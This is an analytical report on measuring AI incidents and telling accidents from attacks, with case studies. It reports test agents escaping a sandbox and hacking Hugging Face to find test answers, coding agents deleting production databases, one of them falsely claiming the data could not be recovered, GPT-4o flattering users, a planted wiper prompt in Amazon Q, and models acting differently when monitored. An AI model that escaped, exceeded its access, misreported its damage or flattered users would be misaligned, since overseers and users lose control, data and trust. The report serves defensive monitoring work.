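Half of the incidents that affected only security involved no misuse. In one of them, Apple's Face ID failed to tell two nearly identical people apart. The number of security incidents is therefore a poor proxy for the number of attacks, although in this sample the number of safety incidents is a fairly good proxy for the number of accidents.

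Misuse accounts for 25% of these incidents, compared with 42% for intentional harm in the AI Incident Database. The two figures cover different periods and use different definitions, so the difference doesn't show that deliberate harm has increased. May and colleagues count ethical as well as technical misuse, so their cases include a navigation algorithm that made delivery drivers take unsafe routes. They also kept only incidents that threatened safety or security, and 50 of the 132 safety incidents involved Tesla's driver-assistance systems.

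Some datasets combine accidents and attacks. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled 9,001 incidents from three databases to study what companies tell investors. Their "system failures" group covers systems that fail, make errors or are attacked. This suits their question, but readers can't use the group's total to compare accidents with attacks. They also found that the AI Incident Database lists the hackers in one incident as deployers alongside Meta, whose AI system they had exploited. A search by deployer would therefore return both the hackers and the company they attacked.

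Better incident forms could record how certain each answer is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for classifying the causes of failure that marks each label as "known" or "potential". It also proposes that people reporting incidents say whether each answer is known, estimated or unknown. If databases did this for intent, researchers could separate an attacker's confession from a journalist's guess about the motive.

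### Why incident counts rise

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD's monitor, which groups news articles about the same event, reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025.

Differences in definition explain part of the gap. The OECD monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in December 2026, and a hazard is an event that could have led to harm but did not. Allmendinger and colleagues removed hazards and duplicates from its records and were left with 6,129 incidents up to September. Sidhu and colleagues find that databases and laws still differ on whether near misses count and whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. If a fraudster obtains 400 wrongful refunds from the refund agent in an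 afternoon, one database might record one incident and another 400.

Even with a fixed definition, a count can rise for several reasons. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts mix how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely someone is to report the harm:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms recorded

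The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% in 2025, but this doesn't show whether AI systems became more dangerous. Harm per use would have fallen by 22% if use of AI had doubled and reporting had stayed the same. It would not have changed if use had stayed the same and people had become 55% more likely to report a harm. Public figures on use, which would help distinguish these cases, are missing for most kinds of harm.

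The OECD offers one adjustment, noting that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. But the volume of AI news is a poor measure of exposure, because a month of big product launches could halve that share without preventing any incidents.

Reliance on the news also affects which harms are recorded. Mengesha and colleagues say that databases built from news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English, and too few slow or widespread harms. An agent that overcharges a thousand customers by £2 each is unlikely to make the news, which suggests that many accidents are missing. But a company that has been hacked may prefer to keep quiet, so many attacks are probably missing too. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the recorded share of intentional incidents could be too high or too low.

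Media interest also changes over time. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and health. Some themes' share of coverage is growing, some themes' share is shrinking, and other themes come and go. A fall in coverage of hacked AI systems could mean fewer attacks or less interest from editors.

Database editors' work can create misleading trends in incident counts. Atherton (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Some were recent, but others came from work on older reports, including a concentrated group from Kosovo. Plotting incidents by date of entry could therefore show a misleading rise in Kosovo that summer. Correcting the dates can be hard because start dates may be missing. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched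 to company filings, 865 had no recorded start date, so the researchers had to use the date in the database.

Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were about individual people, three were safety tests, and three were general accounts based on sources such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold, but neither is a good estimate of how much the danger grew.

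### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues deal with such data by borrowing from epidemiology. An analyst first writes a precise question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which events count and over what period. For the retailer, the question might be "Among conversations in which a customer asks for a refund, how many end in a wrongful refund each month?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares their growth. If exposure grows while harm per use falls, the trend is "mitigating", which suggests safeguards are working. If both grow, the trend is "escalating" and needs urgent attention.

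This is a clear improvement on raw counts, but combining accidents and attacks can still hide an attack. Suppose the agent handles one million refund conversations in March and pays 10 wrongful refunds, all by accident. In April it handles two million. An update has cut accidents to 4 per million, or 8 in total, but a fraudster obtains another 7 refunds. The overall rate falls from 10 to 7.5 per million, so the trend is "mitigating" even though fraud has begun. The retailer would notice the fraud if it assessed fraud separately.

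Mengesha and colleagues recommend that analysts give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The range may often be that wide for attempted attacks. If the retailer can't tell whether it received 50 attempts last month or 50,000, it should say so.

### What companies publish about misuse and failures

Companies could fill some of these gaps, since they have logs that journalists do not. But Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to US securities filings and found that companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. These filings are an unusual source because companies must use them to warn investors of important risks, and may be liable for misleading statements.

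Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem. A general sentence about the risks of AI can count as disclosure, so the 67% figure is less encouraging than it may look. In January 2026, for example, Meta's annual report warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". The phrase covers both attacks and accidents and gives no rate for either, and the study's data list it as a security vulnerability.

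Experience in cybersecurity is a reason to be cautious about relying on such statements. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' disclosures of cyber risk used to be associated with later breaches. In 2011, new guidance led companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed. The association then weakened, which made the disclosures less useful to investors trying to tell companies apart.

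AI providers also publish information about their deployed systems. They usually describe misuse in threat reports, which cover particular fraud or hacking campaigns and may include the number of accounts the provider banned. They describe failures on status pages and in post-mortems, which explain what broke, how long the problem lasted and how engineers fixed it. Both can be informative, but their figures are hard to compare.

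Suppose a provider bans 20,000 accounts for misuse in six months and reports that a software fault spoiled 0.5% of responses over three days. The first figure counts accounts, while the second is based on responses. One person may have opened 50 of the banned accounts, and an account may have sent one harmful request or a thousand. Unlike the number of bans, the 0.5% has a denominator, but it covers only the three days of the fault and doesn't measure errors in the rest of the six months.

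Converting both figures to events per million conversations would give them the same unit, but they would still depend on how much was detected. With a better detector, the provider could ban 40,000 accounts in the next six months even if misuse had not changed. To make the figures comparable, the provider would have to state the period, the number of conversations it checked, and an estimate of the cases it missed. It would also have to say how many banned users had attacked the model's safeguards and how many had used a working system to do harm.

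Providers vary widely in the monitoring they say they do. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety and security frameworks of 11 AI developers. Eight developers explicitly say they have a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, seven that they monitor users, and six that they monitor what their systems produce. Only five clearly describe how they respond to incidents. Publishing an error rate is not among the practices compared. The frameworks concentrate on severe risks, so a company may well track ordinary errors without describing that work in its framework.

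OpenAI's framework includes both adversarial testing and monitoring to catch adversarial users. It refers to an incident response plan, but Sidhu and colleagues found no operational details. Microsoft has tools to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, and it requires product teams to collect user feedback and deal with problems that appear after release. Honest customers complain when a system fails them, but attackers have no reason to report a successful attack, so user feedback is more likely to reveal accidents than attacks.

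Sidhu and colleagues also describe how developers monitor in layers. Fast classifiers check inputs and outputs as they occur, and slower, more thorough ones examine any interaction that the fast ones flag. Other monitors periodically search the combined logs for patterns that aren't visible in a single conversation. The same layers could detect both accidents and attacks.

Automatic monitors still miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study could count only incidents that somebody found, so monitors may have missed a larger share.

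A company with two independent sources of incident reports can estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose automatic monitors find 60 incidents, customers report 50, and 30 appear in both lists. The monitors found 30 of the 50 that customers reported, or 60%, so their 60 incidents are probably about 60% of the total. That suggests a total of about 100 incidents, of which 80 appear in at least one list and 20 in neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

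The method is much less reliable for attacks. It assumes that an event missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. A fraudster who has learned to evade the monitors won't report herself, and the retailer's honest customers may never see what she did. Her attacks would then be missing from both lists, so the estimate would be too low.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST asked practitioners what makes it hard to monitor deployed AI systems. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the results into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the last column apply these categories to the refund agent.

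| Category | Question | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of delivery dates it misreads |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response time and hours offline |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its quality high? | Share of customers who understand why it refused a refund |
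| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Share of paid testers who obtain a wrongful refund |
| Compliance | Does the system follow relevant laws and rules? | Share of refunds paid within the legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether wrong refusals fall mainly on poorer customers |

Most accidents in which the agent itself fails would come under functionality, and attacks would come under security. But the retailer still has to decide how to classify each event. A wrongful refund is a functionality problem if the customer was honest and a security problem if she knew the rare wording. The retailer may not be able to tell which from its logs. Rao and colleagues note that even Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use its chatbot, cannot definitively establish a user's intentions.

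People who find a problem face the same difficulty. One participant said it was still unclear where to report a model's behaviour and where to report a traditional security flaw. If a researcher discovers the refund agent's rare wording, the product team may tell her to contact security, and the security team may reply that nobody has broken into anything. The retailer could avoid this by having one address for all reports and letting its own staff classify them.

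Participants were also unsure what should happen after an alarm. Some had no clear plan for dealing with an anomaly they had found, and others asked who was responsible for fixing incidents. A shared alarm needs particularly clear instructions, because a faulty update may require restoring the previous version, while an attack may require preserving evidence and blocking an account.

**Methods and visibility.** Some challenges were common to all six categories. Participants lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and its results could be uncertain. Metrics often depended on how a system was used, which one participant said made it hard to build common monitoring tools. Companies also had limited knowledge of the models and services they bought. The retailer, for example, may not know that its provider has changed the model behind the refund agent. More detailed logs would help it find the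 causes of problems but would also record more of its customers' private information.

New versions of AI systems arrive faster than people can check them. Companies under pressure to release products have little reason to pay for monitoring, and even less to publish incidents that could embarrass them. Qualified staff are scarce and expensive. These problems affect both accident and attack monitoring, so using the same team and logs for both could save money.

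Rao and colleagues add that some models appear to behave differently when monitored, which would make their monitored behaviour a poor guide to how they behave unmonitored.

The workshops are good evidence of the problems practitioners encounter, but not of how common each problem is. Two of the three workshops were invitation-only, and the organisers worked from notes, not recordings. Human factors took up a larger share of the participants' remarks than of the literature, while security took up a smaller share. The difference in security could mean companies worry less about attacks than researchers do, or just that few security specialists attended.

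### Whether monitoring practice covers attacks

A larger review suggests that much of the work on monitoring pays little attention to attacks. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) examined 136 studies, 100 of them academic publications and 36 "grey literature" such as blogs, white papers and tool documentation. The most common reason for monitoring was gradual loss of accuracy in the grey literature (28%) and safety violations in the academic literature (17%). Attacks on security and privacy accounted for 5% or less.

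The review also recorded what people monitor. Robustness, which includes performance under adversarial inputs, accounted for 6% of the academic literature and 2% of the grey literature. Data drift, a change in the inputs a system receives, accounted for 18% of the academic literature and 26% of the grey literature. Naveed and colleagues compared dozens of monitoring tools by whether they covered data, model behaviour, infrastructure and responsible use, but the comparison has no column for detecting attacks.

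This probably understates how much work exists on attacks. The review excluded studies of large language models, the usual targets of jailbreaks and prompt injection, and papers that only describe a method for detecting drift or unfamiliar inputs. Security researchers may also describe their work in other terms. Still, a team that based its monitoring on the reviewed studies would have far fewer ways to track attackers than to track accuracy.

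Tools for detecting drift might catch some attacks by chance, because hostile messages can differ from ordinary ones. One of the most common is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It compares two samples by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, such as the share of messages below each possible length. For two samples of n messages each, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about:

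1.36 × √(2/n)

If the retailer compares two months with a million conversations each, the gap has to exceed 0.0019 to set off the alarm. The fraudster's 400 conversations are 0.0004 of the month's total, so they can widen the gap by at most that much, even if all her messages are far longer than anyone else's. She would need about 1,900 conversations to set off the alarm by herself. A small change in how ordinary customers write, such as shorter messages during a sale, could set it off much more easily.

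## Case reports: events in which the indicators misled

An attack can set off an alarm and still go unrecognised, because responders may look only for a fault. In 2017, attackers used malware now known as Triton to get into the emergency system that shuts down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia when conditions become dangerous. The plant shut down unexpectedly in June, but nobody discovered the attackers until it happened again in August.

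### Triton: an attack mistaken for a fault

The first shutdown came on a Saturday evening, when few engineers were at work. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) gives two conflicting accounts of the investigation. In one, Julian Gutmanis, a security expert who joined the response in August, said that the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, had examined the logs and hardware, dealt with what it thought was a mechanical problem, and declared the system fit for use. InfoSec News also gives a mechanical glitch as the first explanation.

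Schneider said its staff were not at the plant. By its account, the owner removed the main processors from one system and sent them to a laboratory in California, but cutting the power had erased their memory. The laboratory could test only whether the controllers still performed their safety function, and it found no fault and sent them back. In both accounts, the equipment passed its final tests and nobody found the intruders.

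If Schneider's account is right, the clean result was itself a reason to suspect an intruder. Suppose intruders cause 1 in 100 unexpected shutdowns, faults cause the rest, and a laboratory finds 80% of the faults. When it finds nothing, the chance of an intruder rises from 1% to about 5%. That is still low, but the operators of a plant that handles poisonous gas could reasonably search its network before restarting. The first edition of IEC 61511 required companies to monitor the cause of any false trip, and a result of "no fault found" doesn't identify one.

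The shutdown on 7 August involved six controllers. *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware* (Sobczak, 2019) reports that control-room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. This time the owner suspected an attack, and investigators found the malware. It had taken about two months to correct the earlier diagnosis. Rob Lee, head of the security company Dragos, said the attackers had been in the owner's network since 2014.

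The company's antivirus software had also flagged a hacking tool, and someone had connected from the office network to the engineers' workstations. Engineers usually look after shutdown systems while security staff watch the network, so neither group was well placed to see that these warning signs were related.

The product's reliability record was no help either. Darknet Diaries quotes an advertisement saying that these systems had run for more than 600 million hours without a failure on demand. At one demand per system per year, that would be about 68,000 demands, and the rule of three would put the probability of failure on demand below about 0.00004, which is in the SIL 4 range. Even if the advertisement was accurate, the record came from systems that nobody had tampered with, so it could not be used to predict how one would behave under an attacker's control.

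A flaw in the attackers' code caused false trips, which exposed the attack. Without the flaw, the shutdown system's record would have looked perfect until the plant needed the system. According to Gutmanis, the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

### Hugging Face: an accident mistaken for an attack

In July 2026, Hugging Face made the opposite mistake, though with much better reason. The language models it uses to separate real signs of intrusion from noise in its security data flagged a takeover of several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company also reported the incident to law enforcement.

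Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was meant to have no direct internet access. The models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Hugging Face had correctly identified the intrusion and much of the damage, but it could not tell from its log of more than 17,000 events that no person had intended the attack.

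OpenAI had also misread its own warning signs. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says a team noticed in late May that test agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed an internal server that supplied software packages. Staff opened a security incident, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and resumed testing. The response leaders did not know how significant the messages were. The agents had regained internet access by 8 July and began breaking into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

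A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it made the connection the next day, 16 days after the server crashed and nine days after the intrusion began. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites two people who said that OpenAI realised its role only after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI replied that the story had several inaccuracies but did not specify them. The delay did harm in any case, because the agents kept working on OpenAI's internal networks and gained full control of a research cluster.

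Calling this event an accident needs some defence. In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objects that people decided to switch off the safeguards. That decision may well make OpenAI responsible, but it does not make the event an attack unless someone intended the break-in. It is harder to say whether an agent's own plan should count as intent. One agent described the access as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, and the intrusion still went ahead.

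Whether the event was labelled an accident or an attack made little difference to Hugging Face's first steps, since it had to close the same security holes and replace the same credentials either way. The label did matter for stopping the activity at its source, because only OpenAI could halt the tests and Hugging Face did not know to ask it to.

### Robotaxi cones: a safe response turned into a weakness

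In July 2023, members of a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis. A cone disabled the car and forced it to stop, according to Curry (2023) in *San Francisco group placing traffic cones on self-driving cars to disable them*. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reported that the car stayed where it was until a technician reset it. The group was protesting before a vote on whether two operators, Cruise and Waymo, could expand their services. In an NPR story that KQED carried, an organiser said the cones made a funny image that could captivate people.

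A driverless car should stop when it meets a problem it can't handle, because stopping is usually safer than driving on. The activists used this response to take cars out of service. This was an attack because they did it deliberately, even though they wanted publicity and not a crash. Al-Eryani's network monitor has a similar weakness, since an attacker who can make it uncertain can force it to hand over control.

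A crash metric, such as crashes per million miles, would not register the stopped cars, because they hit nobody and drove no miles. An availability metric, such as the share of planned service hours in which a car can carry passengers, would fall as soon as a car stopped.

Across a whole fleet, though, the fall could be too small to notice. Suppose an operator has 200 cars that each work 16 hours a day, and activists stop ten of them in one evening. Mission Local reported that crews could arrive in as little as 10 minutes. If each stop lasted that long, the operator would lose under two of its 3,200 service hours, or about 0.05%. A Cruise spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little impact on its fleet, which may have been true, but a fleet average would not show a blocked street. Later that month, the group posted a message mocking Cruise for trapping drivers when two of its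 cars stalled at opposite ends of a block.

A more useful metric is the number of stops that need a technician, broken down by place and hour. If the 200 cars together need a technician three times a day and a twentieth of their service is in one neighbourhood, the chance of two such stops there in a given 45 minutes is about 1 in 40,000. A cluster like that would be worth investigating at once, although a faulty map could cause it too.

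Even this metric could miss a protest that spans two companies. Mission Local's reporter watched the group stop two cars within 45 minutes, one from Waymo and one from Cruise. Each company's data would have shown a single stop, but a city or regulator with data from both could have seen the cluster. Nobody needed the data to find the cause, because the activists posted their protest online.

### Deleted data, with and without an attacker

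In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live production database during a freeze on changes. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version, but he recovered it anyway, Fortune (2025) reported. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's own documentation, a rollback covered database changes. The agent's false claim delayed the recovery, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page.

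An agent's report of the damage it caused is sometimes right, but it is not a reliable indicator. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that wrongly deleted about 48,000 files and told the developer immediately, though the story is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. After a deletion, an operator should check the backups directly.

A similar accident in 2026 is better documented because the company that hosted the data published its own account. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the accident to 24 April, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

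*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, the host. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to request the deletion. The token was valid for everything in the customer's account, so Railway's system treated the request like any other authorised automated request. A monitor for failed logins or unknown users would not have flagged it.

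The state of the backups was also misleading. The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data (Tom's Hardware, 2026). By 27 April, Railway had restored the database, apparently in full. The OECD's entry from the same day lists significant data loss, so a researcher who grades incidents by severity would need to check for later corrections.

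In July 2025, a few days before the Replit accident, someone deliberately tried to cause the same kind of damage. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports that an intruder planted a destructive instruction in Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Amazon released the altered version on 17 July. According to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), outside researchers warned of the problem on 23 July and Amazon issued a clean version the next day.

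According to the AWS bulletin *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an error stopped the planted code from running. A count of deleted databases would therefore have stayed at zero for the six days before anyone raised the alarm. If the code had worked, a customer might have seen much the same thing as PocketOS did, an AI assistant deleting data with valid credentials, even though the two events needed different responses.

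| | Accidental deletion at PocketOS | Planted instruction in Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | An automated request to delete live data | A change in a release that no authorised person had approved |
| Containment | Stop the agent, cancel its token and protect the backups | Shut out the intruder, withdraw the version and get every user to remove it |
| Remedy | Narrower tokens and time to undo a deletion | Tighter access to the source code and a check of every release |

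Mistaking an attack for an accident would be more dangerous here than the reverse. A customer who only restored the database would still have the planted instruction on their computer, and so would other customers. Amazon told users to remove the affected version even though its code could not run.

Railway now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, as it already did for those made through its dashboard. The delay gives customers time to recover from a deletion by a confused agent or an attacker, unless the attacker can cancel the delay. It does not protect against theft, because nobody can undo the copying of a password. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was on Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Thoughtworks' *Attackers are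 targeting the AI tools that produce our software* reports that up to 5,000 users were potentially affected and that the code tried to give an outsider lasting access to their computers.

The accident at PocketOS and the attack on Amazon Q shared one cause, a token with inappropriate permissions. AWS found that an automated part of its build process held such a token, which let the intruder change the code. PocketOS's agent used a token with far more access than its task required. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself.

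### GPT-4o: a failure behind good ratings

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

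Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. Willison, a software developer, saw this as the biggest mistake, because OpenAI had trusted the metrics over the experts' judgment.

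The user ratings in the A/B test were a weak check because OpenAI's update had added a training reward based on the same kind of rating, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to answers. A model trained to win approval should score well on a measure of approval. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which can make a metric misleading even without an attacker.

An average rating can also hide rare but serious harm. Suppose an A/B test covers 100,000 conversations, and the share of users who approve rises from 80% to 82%. In 30 of those conversations, the new version encourages a reckless decision that the old one would have questioned. Even if all 30 users disapproved, the approval rate would be only 0.03 percentage points lower. Some of them would probably approve, since they got the answer they wanted.

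OpenAI had safety tests that could block a release, but these mainly covered harm by malicious users. It used its tests for problems such as invented facts and deception more to track progress than to block releases. The release process was therefore better prepared for misuse than for a model that went wrong on its own. Naveed and colleagues found the reverse imbalance in published work on monitoring, which covered accuracy far more than attacks.

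Within two days of the full release, early use and user feedback showed OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. This should also help against attacks on the ratings, because if a group of users deliberately approved flattering answers to influence training, the ratings would look as good as they did in this case.

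### Which metrics would have caught both kinds of event

In most of these events, the indicator was accurate, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it. For example, the controllers did pass their tests, and users did like the new GPT-4o.

| Event | What the indicators showed | First interpretation | What corrected it | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | Shutdown, then controllers that worked | Mechanical fault, or no fault | A second shutdown | About two months |
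| Hugging Face | Intrusion by an AI agent | Attack | OpenAI's investigation | Nine days from the start of the intrusion |
| Robotaxi cones | Little change across the fleet | Minor nuisance, according to Cruise | The activists' own publicity for the cause; no agreed measure of the effect | Cause known almost at once |
| PocketOS | Authorised request, no visible backups | Permanent loss | Railway's recovery of the data | About three days |
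| Amazon Q | No deletions | Normal release | Outside researchers | Six days from release |
| GPT-4o | Good tests and ratings | Improvement | Use and feedback after release | Two days from full release |

The number of automated accounts and tokens with more access than they need is one of two metrics that would have been useful for both accidents and attacks. It is a leading indicator because it would have pointed to a weakness at PocketOS and at Amazon before anything happened. An organisation can measure it without knowing who might exploit the weakness or trigger it by mistake. But a low count would not have prevented Triton or the GPT-4o release.

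The other measure is the number of unexpected stops without an established cause, and how long each has been open. Tracking it would have kept the June shutdown at the Saudi plant under investigation. At OpenAI, it might have prompted someone to ask, before testing resumed, why test agents were using a package server so heavily. For robotaxis, the count would need the breakdown by place and hour. A plant with four unexpected shutdowns a year can consider whether each one was an attack, but a fleet with three stops a day needs a quicker way to rule that out.

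Comparing the software in use with the approved version would probably have exposed the changes to the Triconex controllers and to Amazon Q. It would also catch an engineer who installed the wrong version by mistake. It would have missed the GPT-4o problem, because OpenAI had approved that change. The best early sign of that problem was that a few expert testers felt uneasy. A company could record such concerns and require a written answer to each before release, but counting them would not show how serious they were.

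All these metrics look better in hindsight than they are, because it is easy to choose a metric that fits an event whose cause is known. A fairer test would be to run the proposed alarms on a year of old logs, without telling the analysts which events mattered, and count the false alarms and misses.

The six events also cannot show how often indicators mislead, because they were chosen as cases in which the indicators misled. If they were a random sample of incidents, the true share would probably be above 61%. In many of the incidents on the OECD's monitor, the first explanation may have been right.

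The known attacks are also a biased sample. Triton was discovered because its code was flawed, and the code in Amazon Q failed to run. More careful attackers may never appear in a case report. Some of the accounts come from companies with reputations to protect, and the disputes between Schneider and Gutmanis and between OpenAI and Reuters remain unresolved.

A single well-documented case can still refute a general rule. The Triton attack shows that a safety system can pass its functional tests while attackers are inside the plant's network, and the GPT-4o case shows that users can prefer a model that is worse for them. Neither case shows how common such problems are, and an organisation would need its own records to estimate that.
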